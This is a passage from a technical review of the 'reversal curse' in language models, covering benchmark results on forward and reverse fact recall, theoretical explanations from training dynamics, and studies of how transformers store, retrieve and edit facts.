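which leaves out answers that were only partly right or impossible to judge. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and knows the fact if it passes all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues tested encoding without thinking, so that a model could not work out an answer it had not stored, and tested recall both with and without it.

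Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, used web searches to discard those with several possible answers, and graded the responses. Gemini was also one of the models tested, but the choice of grader probably made little difference, since GPT-5's grades matched Gemini's on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 responses.

The order of the two items in Wikipedia determines which questions count as forward. This is a reasonable guess about how the models learned the fact, but other pages may put Paterson first.

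### Encoding, recall and model size

Google's Gemma 3 family shows the effect of size most clearly because it has four versions, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows their results without thinking. The first three columns give shares of all the facts. A fact counts as recalled if the model answered correctly in both directions and both wordings. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives recalled facts as a share of encoded ones.

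| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Encoded and recalled | Recalled, as a share of encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.5% | 0.9% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 32.5% | 10.4% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 23.6% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 40.2% | 36.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 33.7% | 61.6% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 25.8% | 72.2% | 74% |

Encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures grew from about 13% to 40%. Recall failures still grew from 13% to 32% when the models could think first. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models in this family store more facts but are not necessarily better at accessing them.

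The last column suggests a more favorable conclusion. A model that encodes only 14% of the facts can have recall failures on at most 14% of them, so recall failures had room to grow as the models encoded more. But as a share of the facts each model had encoded, they fell at every step. The smallest Gemma could recall about one in sixteen of its encoded facts in every form, and the largest could recall nearly half. The larger models did so even though the facts they added were probably harder, since smaller models had failed to encode them.

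This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of reversal, because a fact counts as recalled only if the model can answer in both directions. It also doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of training data, since the larger versions may have trained on more text.

### The gap between forward and reverse questions

To compare directions, Calderon and colleagues looked only at encoded facts and counted a direction as known if the model passed both of its wordings. Without thinking, GPT-5 knew 82.9% of these facts forward and 74% in reverse. A nine-point gap across around 2,000 encoded facts is far too large to be chance. Twelve of the thirteen models did worse in reverse; the exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

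Wording doesn't explain the gap. In 104 comparisons between questions phrased like Wikipedia and questions phrased naturally, no difference was significant after correction for the number of tests. The type of answer, such as a person or a place, doesn't explain the gap either, because it remained when Calderon and colleagues compared questions with the same type of answer.

The published totals suggest that, out of every 100 facts GPT-5 had encoded, it could answer about 65 in both directions, 18 only forward, 9 only in reverse, and 8 in neither. The nine facts known only in reverse are hard to explain if models simply learn each fact in Wikipedia's order and cannot turn it around. GPT-5 may have met some of these facts elsewhere in the opposite order, or the forward question may have been harder for unrelated reasons.

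GPT-5's reverse score of 74% on WikiProfile is also far above the near-zero scores in the fine-tuning tests. Those tests presented facts about invented celebrities in only one order, while the subjects of Wikipedia articles have usually been written about elsewhere, and those other texts may state the facts in reverse. The two results are compatible if GPT-5 learned most of its reverse answers directly from such text, so the WikiProfile score alone doesn't show that the curse has weakened.

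In the smallest models, most failures were facts missed in both directions. In larger models, facts missed only in reverse became the largest group, at 40 to 50% of failures, with another 15 to 30% missed in both directions. These are shares of a shrinking number of failures, so they do not show that reversal gets worse with size. As a model learns more, there are fewer facts it can't answer in either direction, and failures in a single direction make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

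Some reverse questions were easier than a bare reversal would have been. "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many right answers, so the benchmark asks which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered there. A model that has read a list of Cortellesi's films can answer *There's Still Tomorrow* without any link from the festival to the film. The reverse question about Love and Money mentions former members of Friends Again, and an article about that earlier band might well name the later one. These additions make each question fair, but the true gap may be wider than nine points as a result.

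### Recognizing an answer without reversing the fact

In the multiple-choice format, however, reverse questions were easier than forward ones for nine of the thirteen models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model without a two-way association between the items should struggle with reverse questions in any format. They conclude that the models do have this association and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

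This inference is flawed because the options let a model answer using only the forward link from a band to its members. Suppose a model has to choose which band Bobby Paterson helped to form, and the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. It can start from the name "Love and Money", retrieve the band's members, find Paterson, the bassist, among them and pick that option, without having to recall the band from his name alone.

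Bayes' rule makes the point more exactly. If *a* is a candidate answer and *b* is the description in the question, then

P(a | b) = P(b | a) × P(a) / P(b)

The term P(b | a) is a forward prediction, which the model has learned to make. Nwadike and colleagues note that an autoregressive model could in principle answer any reverse question with forward predictions, but it would have to try every possible sequence of words as *a*. With four options, it needs only four forward checks. If the options are about equally common, the right one is whichever makes the description most likely.

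Fine-tuned models provide evidence that recognition can work like this. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters learned facts about the invented celebrities. When the name had come first in training, the models scored between 0.3% and 3.9% on open questions that gave the description and asked for the name, but between 65% and 78% when they could choose from four names, where guessing would score 25%. The models could therefore recognize answers that they almost never produced, just as in WikiProfile.

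A hidden two-way association could also explain that result, but it can't easily explain what happened when the description had come first. In that case the models scored between 85% and 94% on open questions asking for the name, such as who composed "Abyssal Melodies". A two-way association should have made the multiple-choice version easy too, but the models scored only 22% to 31% when choosing the name from a list of four, which is about what guessing would give.

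The proposed explanation is that these models start from the names in the prompt and retrieve what follows them, which works only for facts learned with the name first. When the experimenters prompted the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, that fact had a name as its subject in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. One fine-tuned model, asked about "Abyssal Melodies", wrote that a different person on the list had composed it and then chose that person.

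The experiments used small models and invented facts, so they don't prove that GPT-5 answers multiple-choice questions in the same way, although a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did show the same pattern. At the least, a model would be expected to succeed on multiple-choice questions with or without a two-way association, so its success doesn't show that one exists. The wording of a question can also help rule out some options. The question about Paterson mentions former members of Friends Again, so a careful guesser could rule out that band without knowing anything about him.

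He and colleagues found that showing a model both names doesn't always remove the effect of order. Their yes-or-no questions contained both spouses' names, and OLMo 2 still did much better when the famous spouse's name came first. The question format may explain the difference from multiple-choice results. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to rate the right option above three others, while a yes-or-no question requires it to be confident about a single pair.

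WikiProfile's division between encoding and recall has a related weakness. Both encoding questions run forward, from the start of the article to the second item. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that even models trained to answer in both directions seem to store the two directions as distinct entries. If GPT-5 stores facts this way, it could have an entry that leads from the band to Paterson and none that leads back. It would then pass the encoding test, and its failure on the reverse question would count as a recall failure even though it had never stored the entry it needed. Calderon and colleagues still found the gap when they repeated their analysis without restricting it to encoded facts. This suggests that their selection of facts didn't create the gap, but it doesn't show that the reverse failures are failures of recall.

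### Thinking and the remaining asymmetry

Thinking helped most with reverse questions. It raised GPT-5's score on encoded facts by about 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on forward ones, cutting the gap from about nine points to two. The gap also narrowed for most of the other models.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Gemma 3 family were the exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash hadn't done worse in reverse to begin with. The Gemma models had no special training in thinking, so Calderon and colleagues prompted them to reason step by step. This made the three larger Gemmas more likely to get at least one of the eight answers right, but less likely to be right consistently. The researchers suspect that the benefit depends on training a model to think, but they note that the model families also differ in other ways.

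The researchers argue that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has encoded. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without it, compared with no more than about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Since the questions don't require several steps of reasoning, the researchers consider this a simpler explanation than deduction from other facts.

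Forward recall could also produce the same numbers on reverse questions. A model that thinks can list some Scottish bands of the 1980s, recall the members of each and stop when it reaches Paterson, in effect turning the question into multiple choice and checking each option in the forward direction. This would work only if the model had encoded the forward fact, so it too predicts larger gains on encoded facts. It also explains why reverse questions should benefit more than forward ones. The scores alone can't distinguish this process from direct retrieval of a reverse link, so controlled tests of thinking on facts with a known training order are more informative.

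The size of the remaining asymmetry depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed on about 26% of encoded facts in reverse and 17% forward, a ratio of about 1.5. With thinking, the rates were roughly 7% and 5%, a ratio of about 1.4, though rounding makes this second ratio uncertain. The two-point gap seems to be small mainly because failures in both directions had become rare. The drop from 26% to 7% matters to users who want correct answers, but the ratio is a better measure of whether the model treats the two directions alike, and it changed much less.

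Larger models also get more reverse questions right, but they still do worse on them than on forward questions. The share of facts that Gemma 3 could answer without thinking in both directions and both wordings rose from 1% at 1 billion parameters to 37% at 27 billion. Yet Gemma 3 at every size, and the larger models from OpenAI and Google, failed only the reverse questions more often than only the forward ones. Larger models may have learned more facts in both orders while remaining unable to reverse the rest, or they may have become somewhat better at reversal. WikiProfile can't be used to tell which explanation is right because it doesn't record which facts each model saw in only one order.

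No one appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on models newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Later releases may not do better. GPT-5.2 encoded 92.1% of the facts and recalled 56.6% of them without thinking, while the older GPT-5 encoded 95.3% and recalled 61.6%.

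## Why learning to predict B from A leaves A unpredictable from B

We can't tell from scores on real-world facts whether larger models are better at reversal, so it helps to consider what theory predicts. If training on "A is B" fails to teach "B is A" for reasons unrelated to model size, we should have little expectation that larger models will do better on isolated facts.

### What one training step changes

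Berglund and colleagues sketched an explanation. When a model trains on the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the update may change the model's internal representation of Barrington to include information about her film. It would be sensible for the same update to change the representation of the film too, in case someone asks about the film later. But the update, which Berglund and colleagues call "myopic", depends only on how the model predicted the film from the name, not on whether it will ever have to predict the name from the film.

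They also cite Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training examples influence a model's outputs. Examples that presented A and B in the same order as the test had far more influence than examples that reversed them. The estimates rest on a series of approximations, but they come from pretrained models rather than models fine-tuned on invented facts.

A toy model makes the sketch concrete. Give each token an input vector *e*, which represents it in the prompt, and an output vector *u*, which represents it as a possible next token. All the vectors have length 1 and *d* dimensions, where *d* is the model's width. A matrix *M* holds everything the model has learned. The score for token *j* after token *i* is

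score(i → j) = e_i · M · u_j

and a higher score means a higher probability. The simplest way to raise the score for B after A is to add the outer product of e_A and u_B to *M*. (The outer product is the table of every number in e_A multiplied by every number in u_B.) A real training step would also lower the scores of other tokens after A, but that hardly matters here. The step changes the two scores as follows:

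change in score(A → B) = (e_A · e_A)(u_B · u_B) = 1

change in score(B → A) = (e_B · e_A)(u_B · u_A)

The forward score rises by 1 because a vector of length 1 has a dot product of 1 with itself. The change in the reverse score depends on how similar A's vectors are to B's. If d is the width of the model and is large, two random vectors of length 1 are nearly at right angles, and their dot product is typically about 1/√d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. The change in the reverse score is the product of two such dot products, so its size is typically about 1/d. That is about 0.001 for the 350-million-parameter GPT-3, which has a width of 1,024, and 0.00008 for the 175-billion-parameter version, which has a width of 12,288.

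Suppose training continues until the forward score has risen by 10, which multiplies the odds of B after A by about 22,000. At the smaller width, the reverse score moves by about 0.01, so the odds of A after B change by about 1%, up or down. At the larger width, they change by less than 0.1%. The scores of wrong names after B drift by similar amounts, so the right name gains no advantage. The fine-tuning tests on GPT-3 could not have detected an effect this small, since most of them could detect only differences of at least 1 unit of log-probability.

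Some models use the same vector for a token whether it is an input or an output. The reverse change is then (e_A · e_B)², which is never negative, so the right name gains a little on average. But the gain is only about 1/d, so it shrinks as the model gets wider. Extra width does make room for more facts, because each new outer product disturbs the existing ones less. In this toy model, then, a wider network would recall more facts in the forward direction but be no better in reverse.

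The toy model illustrates why width alone need not help, but it does not prove anything about deep networks with learned embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). Real training changes both the vectors and the matrix, and related words end up with similar vectors. If both dot products were 0.5, the reverse score would rise by a quarter of the forward gain. But the model still might not output the right name, because a vector that resembles Barrington's probably also resembles those of other film directors.

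### Weight asymmetry

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues, proves results about a full course of training rather than a single step. The first proof covers a bilinear model, the toy model with one fixed, random vector per token. The training data consists of author-book pairs. All but one appear in both orders, and the remaining pair appears only with the author first. The test is whether the model can predict the author from the book in that pair.

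The theorem compares two losses, where a loss is the negative log-probability of the right answer. With high probability, at every point in training,

reverse loss now / reverse loss at the start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε

where ε can be as small as one likes if the model is wide enough. With ε at 0.01, for example, training could cut the training loss to a thousandth of its starting value, and the reverse loss would still be at least 93% of what it was. The result also holds for a model that starts from pretrained parameters, provided that its initial probabilities for the new pairs are close to those of a random guess.

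The theorem applies only to very wide networks. The required width grows with the fourth power of the number of pairs and the square of the vocabulary size, multiplied by a million and several other factors. For ten pairs and a vocabulary of twenty tokens, this is more than four trillion dimensions, while the largest GPT-3 has 12,288. Zhu and colleagues report that much smaller widths suffice in practice, but the theorem does not directly cover networks of realistic size. In the proof, extra width only strengthens the guarantee that the model will fail.

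The second proof is about a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences of the form "A → B" or "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse, such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of". Some pairs appear in training in both forms, and the rest in only one. All the weights start at zero. During training, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 for every sentence in the training set. For the missing reverse sentences, it never rises above the 1/*M* expected from a random guess, where *M* is now the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

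The proof reduces the model to a table with one row and one column for each token. Each token's row contains the scores of the tokens that might follow it. Training on "A → B" raises the entry in row A, column B, and lowers the rest of row A. To answer the reverse question, the model uses row B, which has stayed at zero because B never came first in training, so all *M* tokens get the same probability. Zhu and colleagues call this an asymmetry of the weights.

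The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In this setup, the prediction depends only on the entity before the arrow, which is the last token of the prompt, so the model can't use the difference between "→" and "←". The rows also share nothing with each other, so the model can't represent a general rule about reversal. Training on thousands of pairs in both orders could therefore teach it nothing about a pair it had seen in only one order. The theorem correctly describes a lookup table, but how far a real transformer behaves like one is an open question.

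A later proof relaxes one of these assumptions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* analyzes a one-layer transformer in which the relation does affect the answer, and the vector for the reverse relation is exactly the negative of the vector for the forward one, so the model starts with the information that the two relations are opposites. Many settings of its weights would fit the forward facts perfectly, including some that also answer the reverse questions. Nothing in the data favors one of these settings over another, but in this model gradient descent, the usual method of training by small steps, tends toward the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that tends to favor simple structure. When the training data contains only forward facts, that matrix has only zeros in the block that would lead from B back to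 A.

This addition is useful because it distinguishes what a model could represent from what training leads it to represent. The same one-layer model does learn to reverse if the data also includes statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", so a shortage of parameters can't be the cause of the failure.

### The same test in deeper networks

Zhu and colleagues then tested multi-layer transformers based on GPT-2, which no proof covers. The standard version had 24 layers and a vocabulary of 800 tokens. It trained on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in only one, with 3,000 passes through the data. They ran the experiment with ten random seeds. The probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1 for the training sentences, but for the 60 missing reversals it stayed at its initial level or fell.

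The result was the same with 12 layers and with 48, with vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens, with names of one, two or three tokens, with different ways of marking word order, and with trained or frozen embeddings. After seeing only the first token, a trained model gave large scores for the trained directions and scores near zero for the missing ones, as in the table from the proof. The learned embeddings of different tokens also remained nearly at right angles. The toy model's assumption about the vectors is therefore a fair description of what training produces, at least on this artificial task.

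The facts in these experiments were more isolated than facts in ordinary text. Each one-way pair appeared in only one kind of sentence, so the model never received B as an input and was never trained to output A. Wang and Sun's transformers did learn to reverse facts about single-symbol entities. They used six pairs of relations and chose the trained direction at random for each fact, so most of their test entities would have been inputs in some facts and outputs in others, though each tested fact was trained in only one direction. They also had at least 2,500 entities in the two-way group, compared with 280 in these experiments. Either difference might explain why their models succeeded even with one layer.

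The first difference fits a finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues that reversal requires training in which the item to be recalled is explicitly a prediction target. But the tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash showed that practice at producing a name is not enough by itself.

### The factorization curse

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the problem in terms of probability and not weights. The joint probability of two items is the probability that they occur together. There are two ways to write it as a product, or factorize it:

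P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

The two products must be equal if all the probabilities describe the same situation. An autoregressive model trains only on the factors in the first product, because A comes first in the text. A text of *n* tokens has *n*! factorizations, one for each order of the tokens, and left-to-right training covers only one of them. Kitouni and colleagues say that a model has the factorization curse if it gives a text a different joint probability when it uses an order it wasn't trained on.

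This account applies beyond the reversal curse, to any question that gives information from later in a training text and asks for something earlier. For example, a database of soccer players might list each name before the player's position, nationality and match history. A model could memorize every entry and still invent names when asked for players of a certain nationality, because it was never trained to predict names from attributes.

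A left-to-right model can assign consistent probabilities to all possible texts and still fail every reverse question. "Barrington directed the film" and "The film's director was Barrington" are different strings, and the rules of probability don't determine the likelihood of one from the likelihood of the other. The failure is a mathematical inconsistency only if the probabilities are taken to describe the fact rather than the wording. Users will normally take them that way, but the training objective concerns only the wording.

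In the simplest experiment, Kitouni and colleagues trained models on made-up pairs of keys and values, each a short series of tokens, along with some questions in both directions. On new questions, a left-to-right model gave the value for a key 100% of the time and the key for a value 0% of the time. The result was the same with 10,000 invented biographies, where the model could give anyone's birth date from their full name but never the full name from the birth date.

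They also built a more realistic test, WikiReversal, from Wikipedia passages with labeled relations. It uses only facts that have a single right answer and follow the order of the passage. After fine-tuning on the passages, the autoregressive model Mistral 7B answered 21% of forward questions and 5.2% of reverse ones correctly. Its reverse accuracy was about the same at the start of fine-tuning, so training on the passages seems to have added almost nothing in that direction. The few correct reverse answers may come from pretraining text that stated the facts in the opposite order.

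*The Factorization Curse* concludes that scale cannot solve the problem. On WikiReversal, it bases this on a comparison between Mistral and a left-to-right model with 100 million parameters trained from scratch, which scored 14% forward and 4.3% in reverse. Mistral, with seventy times as many parameters, scored seven points higher forward and about one point higher in reverse. This fits the claim, but the models also differ in design and in how much text they were trained on before the test, and two models can't establish a trend. The argument from the training objective is stronger than this evidence about size.

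### Computing the reverse answer from forward probabilities

Rearranging the two factorizations gives Bayes' rule, which could let a model recognize the right option in a multiple-choice test by using only forward predictions. The rule applies to open questions too, but the sum in the denominator then has to cover every possible candidate *a*:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / Σ P(B | a) × P(a)

Suppose there are thirty equally common names, and the model gives Barrington's description a probability of 0.5 after her name and one in a million after each of the others. These numbers are made up, but forward training produces results like them. From these forward probabilities, the formula gives a probability above 99.99% for the reverse answer, that the description belongs to Barrington.

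Getting that answer for thirty names would take thirty runs of the model. Without a list of names, the search soon becomes infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion possible two-token names and about six quintillion four-token names. When a user asks who directed the film, an ordinary model uses the prompt to compute scores for the next token instead of searching through names. Those scores depend on what training has taught it to produce after text about the film.

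After one training step on "A then B", the toy model's matrix *M* contains the outer product of e_A and u_B. Multiplying *M* by u_B from the right gives back e_A, the vector for the missing name, so a single multiplication compares every candidate at once. But the model only multiplies *M* from the left, by the input vector of the token in the prompt. For a reverse question that token is B, and the result is almost zero.

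A transformer has no built-in way to use the weights that produce B from A to recover A from B. It could perhaps learn to do the equivalent, by storing a second copy of each fact that leads from B to A, or by generating a few candidates for A in its early layers and checking them in later ones. The proofs for one-layer models don't rule this out for deeper ones. But neither method directly lowers the training loss on a sentence that puts A before B.

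This also means that better forward predictions need not improve reverse predictions. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the description after Barrington's name from 0.5 to 0.9. The reverse answer implied by Bayes' rule becomes slightly more certain, but the model's actual answer may not improve at all.

### Size, depth and the limits of the theory

None of these explanations includes anything that improves with model size. The myopic update depends on which token the model is trained to predict, and that token is the same for small and large models trained on the same sentence. Extra width makes accidental overlap between vectors rarer, and extra layers do not change the training objective. Taken at face value, the theory predicts that strict reversal scores should stay near chance at every size.

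The GPT-3 results fit that pattern, but they don't independently confirm the theorems, which came later and were meant to explain a failure researchers already knew about. The experiments with up to 48 layers add new evidence, but they used tiny vocabularies and no natural language. The proofs cover only one-layer networks. Zhu and colleagues left deeper networks for future work, and no one appears to have proved an equivalent theorem for them since. The identity-bridge paper and the work of Jeon and colleagues on masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides, also rely on one-layer theory.

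Deeper networks may not store facts as the toy model does, which is one reason they might behave differently. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) calls the toy model's method associative memory. The vectors are arbitrary labels, and a separate matrix records which ones go together. The paper contrasts this with geometric memory, in which the positions of the vectors encode the links. In the simplest form of geometric memory, the score for B after A is the dot product of the two vectors. A dot product is the same in either order, so any training that raised the forward score would raise the reverse score by the same amount.

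Their experiments suggest that transformers do have some memory of this kind. They had models memorize the links of a large network in which many separate paths lead out from one central point, then asked for the whole path to a given endpoint. The models succeeded even for endpoints whose paths they had never seen in full, which would be very hard if they could only look up one link at a time. But for the large networks, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found it important to train on each link in both directions to avoid the reversal curse. Smaller ones may not need this. So a partly geometric memory did not prevent the reversal curse, perhaps because transformers still rely heavily on association. In the same study, much simpler models without intermediate layers learned a more strongly geometric arrangement.

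A training objective that treated both orders alike would also have a drawback. Zhu and colleagues point out that it could lead a model to infer "tall is John" from "John is tall".

Berglund and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a model might learn from its training to store facts symmetrically. Pretraining text often gives a fact in both orders, so a model that stored each fact both ways would predict later text better. Ordinary training doesn't reward this directly, because each step is computed only to improve prediction of the current text. Symmetric storage would have to arise as a side effect, for example because one rule that covers thousands of two-way facts is simpler than thousands of separate entries. Wang and Sun's success with single symbols suggests that this can happen. All the models in the GPT-3 tests had been pretrained, so the larger ones should have done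 better if scale made symmetric storage more likely, but they did not do better.

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026), a small study of deeper networks, gives another reason to distinguish a network's capacity from what it learns. It describes the reversal curse in terms of excess risk, which is a model's loss in the reverse direction minus the loss that no model could avoid. If a mother has four equally likely children, even a perfect model has a loss of log 4 when asked to name one, so only the loss above that counts as a failure. This definition includes cases where a network could represent the reverse mapping but has trouble learning it.

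Sahasrabudhe trained transformers with four layers and about 600,000 parameters on pairs of character strings, A and B. Each B went with between 5 and 36 different strings A, so when the model had to predict A from B, a short code in the prompt indicated which one was right. Each A went with only one B, yet learning to predict B from A took between 1.7 and 4.4 times as many training steps. This is probably because the model had to memorize each of those pairs separately, while the ambiguous direction had groups that shared a structure.

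Learning the unambiguous direction first did not reliably speed up the network's later training in the other direction. With 36 strings to a group, the network learned the other direction at 1.31 times the usual speed, but with 5 it learned at 0.75 times the usual speed. Most of these results come from a single run each, and Sahasrabudhe describes the link to language models as an analogy.

Real models also depart from the theory's prediction that reverse accuracy stays exactly at chance. In the parent-and-child tests, Llama-3.1 did far better in reverse than a random guess from its vocabulary would, while the Qwen models scored close to zero. The gradient argument explains why reverse accuracy should be low, but not why one model should do so much better than another.

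## How models store and look up facts

The proofs about the reversal curse cover networks with a single layer, while large language models have dozens. In each transformer layer, attention copies information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network then processes the vector at each token separately. Some researchers have looked for the cause of the curse in these two parts by studying where a model stores a fact and how it retrieves it. This matters for scale because a larger network might store or retrieve facts better even if its training objective is the same.

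### One-way entries

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, found that these layers work as a memory made of keys and values. Leaving out some constants, a layer that receives the vector *x* returns

output = Σ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here kᵢ is a key, vᵢ is the value paired with it, and φ is a simple function that turns the match between *x* and the key into a weight. The keys matched patterns in the training text. The values favored tokens likely to come right after those patterns, especially in the upper layers.

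A memory like this works in only one direction because the layer compares its input only with the keys, so a description stored as a value does not retrieve the name that served as its key. The one-layer transformer in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* has a similar limitation, since forward training leaves its reverse block at zero. Researchers still use the key-value description. For example, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with the output of sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for finding readable patterns inside a network.

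Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves particular facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. They then restored the internal vectors one at a time to see which made "Seattle" likely again. Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward layers contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

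Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers take in a subject and return what the model has memorized about it, and that attention later copies this to the end of the prompt. To test this, they wrote new facts directly into one feed-forward matrix *W*. Their method, ROME, computes a key *k* for the subject and a value *v* that produces the new answer, then changes *W* so that *Wk* = *v* while disturbing the other stored key-value pairs as little as possible. After these edits, GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the new, false answer than to the true one in essentially all cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded.

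But the edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits. The first edit changes the layer's response to the key for the Space Needle, but a prompt about Seattle produces a different key.

Xu, Ma and colleagues tested whether edited models can recall a new fact in both directions, using a benchmark called BAKE, in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023). They later extended the work to newer models. In one example, the edit makes Paris the capital of England. The forward question asks which country Paris is the capital of, and the reverse question asks for the capital of England. After editing with AlphaEdit, a more recent method, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters gave the new answer to 98.45% of forward questions and 0.88%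 of reverse ones. The table compares ROME with ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of edit.

| Model | ROME, forward | ROME, reverse | Fine-tuning, forward | Fine-tuning, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 97.99% | 3.56% | 78.11% | 2.79% |
| Llama-3, 8B | 98.69% | 0.24% | 96.41% | 0.26% |
| Llama-2, 13B | 99.84% | 0.31% | 96.04% | 0.33% |

ROME is designed to write a fact in one direction, so its failure on reverse questions is weak evidence about how ordinary training stores facts. The fine-tuning columns are more informative because fine-tuning is not designed that way, yet it failed just as badly. The larger models did better on forward questions but no better on reverse ones, although the models differ in family as well as size.

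BAKE is in one way harder than the test on invented celebrities. Xu and colleagues kept only the edits for which the model already knew the old reverse answer, so "Paris" has to become more probable than "London". An edit could therefore make the new answer more probable and still score zero. To check for this, they measured the new answer's probability on the reverse question in Llama-3, and most editing methods left it unchanged or lowered it. Putting the edit in the prompt worked much better, but still gave the right reverse answer only 51.78% of the time. GPT-3 had been almost perfect at reversing statements in its prompt, probably because nothing it had learned contradicted them.

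A model that can answer in both directions might still store a fact as two one-way entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined this in models whose training included filling in hidden names. They compared the feed-forward state just before the answer for each of 20 facts with the state for its reversal, and found the two far apart. They then trained a linear classifier on the differences between states. In the left-to-right model, the classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from a pair of unrelated facts. In the blank-filling model, it confused reversals mainly with other facts about the same subject. These results suggest separate storage but don't prove it, because states that lead to different answers should differ somewhat anyway, and a linear classifier would miss a more complicated link.

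Changing the type of model may not be enough to make an edit work both ways. Masked diffusion models can in principle predict either item from the other, but according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an edit fitted to one key can still have no effect on the reverse query. The paper proposes writing keys from both sides of the statement. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) connects consistent edits to the way a model represents relations. If that is right, feed-forward layers don't inevitably make edits one-way.

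A larger model has room for a second entry for each fact, but the extra room does not cause training to write one.

### Binding a name to one entity

Wang and Sun look for the cause at an earlier stage, in how a network represents the people and things its facts are about. They connect the curse to the binding problem from cognitive science, the question of how a brain or network combines scattered information into a single object. Their example is "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone."

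When "Mary Stone" appears in a prompt, the lower layers combine the tokens of her name into a vector. When the model is about to output her name, the upper layers produce a vector that leads to that output. Wang and Sun conjecture that ordinary training doesn't link these two vectors, a problem they call inconsistency. If so, what the model learns about Mary Stone as an answer would be of no use when she is the subject of a question.

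They call their other conjectured cause entanglement. Suppose two entities have the vectors *a* and *b*, and that a feed-forward layer computes these from the activations α and β. The activations overlap if the names are similar. One training step of size η on that layer's output weights changes *a* by

Δa = −η (α · α) gₐ − η (α · β) g_b

where gₐ and g_b are the gradients of the loss for each entity. The first term is the intended update. The second pushes *a* in a direction meant for *b*, and it grows with the overlap between α and β. Wang and Sun expect such distortions to build up from layer to layer, which would make deeper networks worse.

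Both conjectures are based on the success of Wang and Sun's single-symbol networks, which learned to reverse facts whether they had one layer or eighteen. Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name, with ten entities sharing each token. With these names, standard transformers scored 0.0% on the missing reversals, regardless of depth.

A lack of training in producing the names can't explain that score. If every entity took part in one fact for each of the six pairs of relations, and the trained direction was chosen at random, the chance that a tested name was never the answer in its other five facts is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. So about 97% of the tested names would have been prediction targets in at least one other fact.

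To test the inconsistency conjecture, Wang and Sun built a model that always encodes an entity with the same module, whether the entity is the subject or the answer. It follows the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA predicts an internal representation of the missing item instead of the item itself. In this version, a recognition module turns each name into a vector, and a semantic module uses the subject and the relation to predict the answer's vector. Training pulls the prediction toward the recognition module's vector for the right answer and away from its vectors for other entities in the same batch.

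This model could reverse facts, but it got worse with depth. The table gives its mean reciprocal rank, averaged over three runs.

| Layers in the recognition module | Semantic module equally deep | Three times as deep | Six times as deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.594 | 0.573 |
| 2 | 0.814 | 0.565 | 0.402 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.371 | 0.230 |

The best model had two layers in total and the worst had twenty-one. More overlap between names also lowered scores. When twenty entities shared each token, the deeper models could score almost zero.

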